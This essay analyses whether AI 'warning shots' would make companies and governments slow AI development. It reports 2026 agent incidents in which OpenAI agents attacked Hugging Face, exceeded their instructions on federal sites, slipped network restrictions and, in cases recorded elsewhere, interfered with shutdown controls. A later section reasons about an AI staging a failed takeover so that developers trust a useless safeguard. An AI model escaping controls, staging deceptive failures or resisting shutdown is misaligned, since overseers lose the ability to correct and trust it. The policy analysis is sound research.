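titotal expects people to react strongly, perhaps too strongly, to a frightening new threat. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and airline passengers were still taking off their shoes at security twenty years later. The Chernobyl accident helped hold back nuclear power for decades, although titotal considers its death toll surprisingly low. An AI that deliberately killed people would have a similar effect, titotal argues, and the public wouldn't care if the company called it a glitch.

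Nate Soares drew the opposite lesson from COVID-19. In early 2021 he urged people who worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as a practice run. One obvious goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. Few researchers do this work, and no large industry depends on it. But in October 2022 he judged in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) that campaigners had achieved approximately nothing. He expected governments to do no better with AI, where the profits are enormous and the case for expecting disaster is more abstract. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky add that the research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, and that politics may have made the problem harder to fix than before the pandemic.

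*Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the COVID-19 pandemic's excess deaths at 15 to 35 million, at least 5,000 times the toll of September 11. Yet governments have done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater, clean indoor air or otherwise prepare for another pandemic. The number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly governments react.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can be bad at one thing and good at something harder. Other commenters listed international restrictions that have worked fairly well, including those on chemical weapons and ozone-damaging CFCs. But one of them recalled that the philosopher Anders Sandberg had concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern warfare, and industry found substitutes for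 CFCs. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI because many states would like to have them. They spread slowly, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop their spread and could pressure smaller countries. The countries best placed to enforce a limit on AI are also competing to lead in it.

One commenter was more hopeful because governments tend to repeat what they already know how to do. The United States already imposes technology sanctions on China, and many senators want to break up large technology companies. The government might use these measures to slow AI more readily than it would stop funding a small virus laboratory.

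Political scientists call a disaster that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from Thomas Birkland, one of its four authors. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must cause harm or reveal that harm is possible. The harm must fall on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will matter.

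Many people don't respond to warnings. In lecture slides hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland could think of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had changed state policy as much as disasters such as the 1994 Northridge earthquake. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but rarely lead to new laws, because opposing groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

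A new law also doesn't prove that anyone has learned the right lesson. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon coped reasonably well on September 11. Congress nevertheless moved the federal disaster agency, FEMA, into a new department focused on terrorism, and the country became less prepared for natural disasters. Four years later Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the emergency response, though Birkland accepts that it might have overwhelmed the old FEMA too. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the United States invading Iraq after September 11, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used the attacks as an excuse.

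The September 11 attacks are good evidence that a shock can produce a forceful response, but they give little reason to expect that the response will address the cause. After a failed AI takeover attempt, a government might restrict AI development, or it might race to build military AI before an enemy did.

People learn more from a failure when they can find its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the Apollo 1 fire, six of NASA's seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded. US aviation authorities investigate every plane crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. AI companies, however, were still struggling in August 2025 to stop models flattering their users, months after well-publicised cases of psychosis and suicide.

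In 2026 OpenAI could find and close the network flaws its agents had used, much as an aviation engineer would replace a faulty part, but doing so did not explain the agents' behaviour.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 were at most warning shots in the weak sense, so they can't show how people would respond to a failed takeover attempt, only whether lesser harm is enough to make companies and governments slow down.

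After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Profile's Russian news story *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. It also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and monitored its models more closely. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves.

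The second pause came in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. A Romanian story from Mediafax, *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, links the pause to another incident, on 20 September, when an agent in training got around network restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

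OpenAI said it would not put that model back into training and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also expected to need to pause again as AI developed. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes stronger containment and has a section on resuming training. Weak warning shots can therefore make a developer stop more than once. But the first pause lasted only two weeks, and within a month of the second, OpenAI was writing about how to resume.

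Governments were divided. ITWeb reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress to urgently regulate large AI models. President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. He rejected what he called overly burdensome regulation and introduced a voluntary framework for leading developers. In October, three US agencies (NIST, CISA and the NSA) published ten practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that these practices are also voluntary.

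| Response | Did the incidents cause it? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Yes, at least in part | No, OpenAI decides when to resume |
| OpenAI's pause of some work on its Astra model | Mainly tests of its hacking ability | No, OpenAI applies its own rules |
| California's subpoena | Yes | Yes, OpenAI must respond |
| State attorneys general's appeal to Congress | Yes | No, unless Congress acts |
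| Federal guidance on rogue agents | Probably, given its subject | No |
| Trump's voluntary framework | Unclear | No |
| Calls for a slowdown by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably in part | No |

OpenAI would probably have needed to slow its work on Astra even if no agent had escaped. OpenAI's tests indicated that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, and the company requires stronger safeguards for a model that capable. Trump's refusal to slow down also had little to do with the incidents, since he cited competition with China as his reason.

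In a 2020 debate, Kokotajlo expected weak warning shots to make institutions moderately more cautious, while Rohin Shah thought they could have a major effect. Events up to late October 2026 fitted Kokotajlo's forecast better, but the incidents were much milder than some of the harms Shah had in mind, such as an AI blowing up a building.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests why the response was limited. It lists conditions for a warning to lead to effective action. The event must come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. They must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready.

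The Hugging Face attack left little doubt about who was to blame, because OpenAI admitted within days that its models were responsible, but it made a weaker impression on the public. The post compares two earlier attacks on infrastructure by human hackers. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing systems led the company to shut down a major US fuel pipeline. The attack did no physical damage, but it caused panic buying and drew in the White House. Most people have never used Hugging Face, so in this respect the attack on it resembles the Ukrainian case.

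The attack also led companies to build more AI products. The chipmaker Nvidia initiated an alliance of more than 100 organisations to develop shared security standards for AI agents. Nvidia also launched a platform that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their permissions. These measures may well help against weak or careless agents. But they make it easier to keep deploying agents, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that demand for AI defences can replace pressure to slow AI development.

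The year 2026 can also be seen more hopefully. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that a single disaster seldom changes policy, and that change usually follows repeated experience of the same problem. Many incidents occurred within a few months in 2026, and people had begun to count them. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 since 2022, including cases where agents interfered with shutdown controls.

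AI may be slowed even if people don't believe in a takeover. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes a route in which anger about many harms unites people against AI companies and makes it politically damaging for the government to support them. The state attorneys general were reacting to hacking and took no position on whether AI might seize power. If this route works, a failed takeover attempt would add less to the response than in the hopeful reading, because other harms would already have produced much of it.

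### What would change people's minds

In a study with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked which events would change their estimates. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They would raise this to 1% if an evaluation group found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. No other event explained more of the disagreement between the two sides.

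A real disaster would change the sceptics' estimate less. They would raise it only to 0.25% if a series of escalating incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

The sceptics may have changed their estimates so little because they expected such a disaster to provoke a strong response that made later catastrophe less likely, not because they were indifferent to the deaths. We can't tell from the estimates alone, because each one combines how dangerous AI is with how well people would handle it. It would help to ask the same people whether they would support a pause after the disaster, and for how long. Even a ten-year pause would end, and governments' poor preparation for another pandemic suggests that they might waste the time.

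Two people can also see the same event very differently. Evidence that moves a sceptic from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about ten. Someone who started at 10% and gave the evidence the same weight would end up at about 53% and would probably want to stop AI development at once, while the sceptic would still think there was a 99% chance that things would turn out fine. The disaster, which multiplies the odds by 2.5, would move the more worried person from 10% to about 22%.

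Businesses are already worried about AI agents, though mostly about failures more ordinary than takeover attempts. According to ITWeb, 49% of security decision-makers named agentic AI as a concern in a 2026 survey by the research company Forrester. Gartner, another research company, predicts that by 2029 at least 70% of organisations using AI agents in their operations will have had a serious security, service or cost incident partly because of poor controls. Companies that expect such incidents may prepare for them better, but they may also treat the next break-in as routine, which would make it less likely to change anyone's view of AI.

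For a warning to work, people must also agree on what happened. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the worsening information environment as one reason warnings may no longer work as they used to. Some people suspected that the 2026 incidents were publicity stunts, and it would be even easier to suspect this of a takeover attempt that failed before doing any visible damage.

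### Warnings that mislead

Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that the idea of a warning shot is circular. People say they will worry about a risk after a warning shot, but they count something as a warning shot only if it makes them worry. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people joked about it and set its words to music, and Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Gwern argues that early attempts at deception will look similarly childish, and that a small child's threat to kill you is funny only because children nearly always grow up to be decent adults.

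Gwern's criticism applies best to events that do no harm. It applies less when agents copy a company's private data, because people can establish that this happened without first agreeing on what it means. A neutral term such as "control incident" also helps, but people who agree that a control incident has occurred may still disagree about how worried to be, and whether to stop AI development or install an update.

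A near miss can even make people less careful. Before many industrial accidents, staff see small faults have no consequences and conclude that they don't matter, a pattern known as the "normalisation of deviance". According to Mediafax, something similar happened at OpenAI. When an agent tried to reach the outside world and didn't get the information it was seeking, reviewers sometimes concluded that the attempt had failed, even though the agent had already sent requests to outside services.

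titotal accepts that a laughably bad attack could reassure people, but thinks this would matter only if there were few rogue systems. If a stronger attack followed the first, and then a stronger one still, people would see where things were heading. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to it instead. If an AI tries a little harder to escape tomorrow, they argue, it won't be news, and a more competent attempt later will be an old story.

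Whether people respond to warnings in time depends partly on how many takeover attempts AI systems make before one could succeed. A long series of growing attacks would be hard to ignore. But if each generation of models is much stronger than the last, people might see only one weak attack before they face a system that can take over.

#### Staged failures

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, points out that an AI could fail on purpose. It might attempt a takeover, let its developers catch it, and stop trying once they added a simple safeguard, such as a new instruction. The developers might conclude that the safeguard works and rely on it for a much stronger model. An AI that had already copied itself elsewhere could also stage a failure to frighten people into halting rival projects, which would give it more time to prepare.

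Suppose developers think there is a 30% chance that a safeguard works, and a 5% chance that the misbehaviour would stop by coincidence if the safeguard doesn't work. If the misbehaviour stops, they should be about 90% confident in the safeguard. But if the model understands the test, and there is a 50% chance that it would pretend that a useless safeguard had worked, they should be only about 46% confident.

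For this reason, Lermen doubts that we can learn much about alignment from very capable systems, which, unlike a falling apple, may know that they are being measured. This is a serious problem for studying a strong schemer, but less of a problem for studying the early attempts that replacement might produce. Staging a failure helps only an AI that has something to gain later. A model that is about to be deleted, and whose successor has different goals, gains nothing by misleading its developers about safeguards. A model might still mislead them if its successor shared its goals or if a copy of it had escaped.

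After a failed takeover attempt, developers could limit what all models can access and search for hidden copies. Both steps would make a takeover harder, whether the failure was real or staged. The main mistake would be to treat the failure as proof that some safeguard works and then give models more freedom.

#### Carrying on with a model that tried to escape

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, doubts that developers would stop using a model even if they caught it trying to escape. A company might justify carrying on by saying that the model was acting out a story from its training data, that the security measures had worked, and that a less careful competitor would overtake the company if it stopped. If a company relied on the model for all its software engineering, like the one in the CoCo-Q story, it would have to shut down most of its work to stop using the model.

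OpenAI dropped the model involved in the September incident, which is some evidence against this. But that model was still in training, so no customers depended on it. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers when it took part in the Hugging Face attack, and it stayed in use, even by the outside investigators. OpenAI had a reasonable defence, since its agents behaved far better under the setup used in its public products. Still, the two cases suggest that a company will give up an unfinished model more readily than one it is selling.

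### Agreeing in advance

If people tend to explain warnings away after they happen, they could decide beforehand what would count as one. Before an incident, nobody knows which company's model will be at fault, so companies have less reason to argue for a definition that suits them.

Under one proposed minimum policy, an AI company would publicly disclose the first evidence it finds that a model in use is scheming, such as a serious attempt during normal work to escape or sabotage research. The company would also stop almost all use of that model and of every model at least as capable. Any decision to resume using them would have to involve a third party with no conflict of interest.

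This would answer Shlegeris's doubt if companies kept to it, but the six-week wait for evidence about the Hugging Face attackers' motives suggests that proving a model is scheming could take a long time. A rule could avoid this delay by requiring a company to stop as soon as an agent breaks into an outside system, whatever its motive. Whether the agent was scheming would then matter only for deciding when to resume.

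Such a rule would give a company a reason not to look for break-ins, since it would have to stop whenever it found one. Anthropic discovered its three cases by searching its old records, and it might have been slower to search if each discovery had meant a month without its best model. The rule would therefore need to penalise a company more for an incident that outsiders uncover than for one it reports itself, or give outsiders access to the records.

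Researchers could also ask sceptics in advance what evidence would persuade them. They could design a demonstration of dangerous behaviour, describe it to politicians or military leaders, and get them to agree beforehand that its success would require action. This would make it harder for them to dismiss the result afterwards.

The agreement has to be specific to work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once said he would support much stronger regulation if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about it to write good rules. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown, according to Condon. He may have changed his position because the evidence met his condition, but the condition was too vague for anyone else to check.

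People also need a policy ready to adopt. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls it a fantasy that smaller disasters will bring easy support for AI safety, and argues that regulation "cannot be written in blood alone". DeLeo and colleagues find that the opportunity for change usually lasts only while the public and the media are paying attention. The *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a law within about a year and a half, but Congress had long debated the subject by then. An AI treaty begun only after a failed takeover attempt would probably take much longer, and the next model might arrive before the treaty was finished.

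Preparing for warnings can encourage people to exaggerate them. Researchers who think the danger is great may be tempted to present an ambiguous experiment as proof, and after a few such claims the public may stop listening. At worst, somebody might provoke a real incident to trigger the response they had planned. Agreeing beforehand on clear criteria for a warning would help limit exaggeration, because researchers couldn't later present a weaker result as meeting them.
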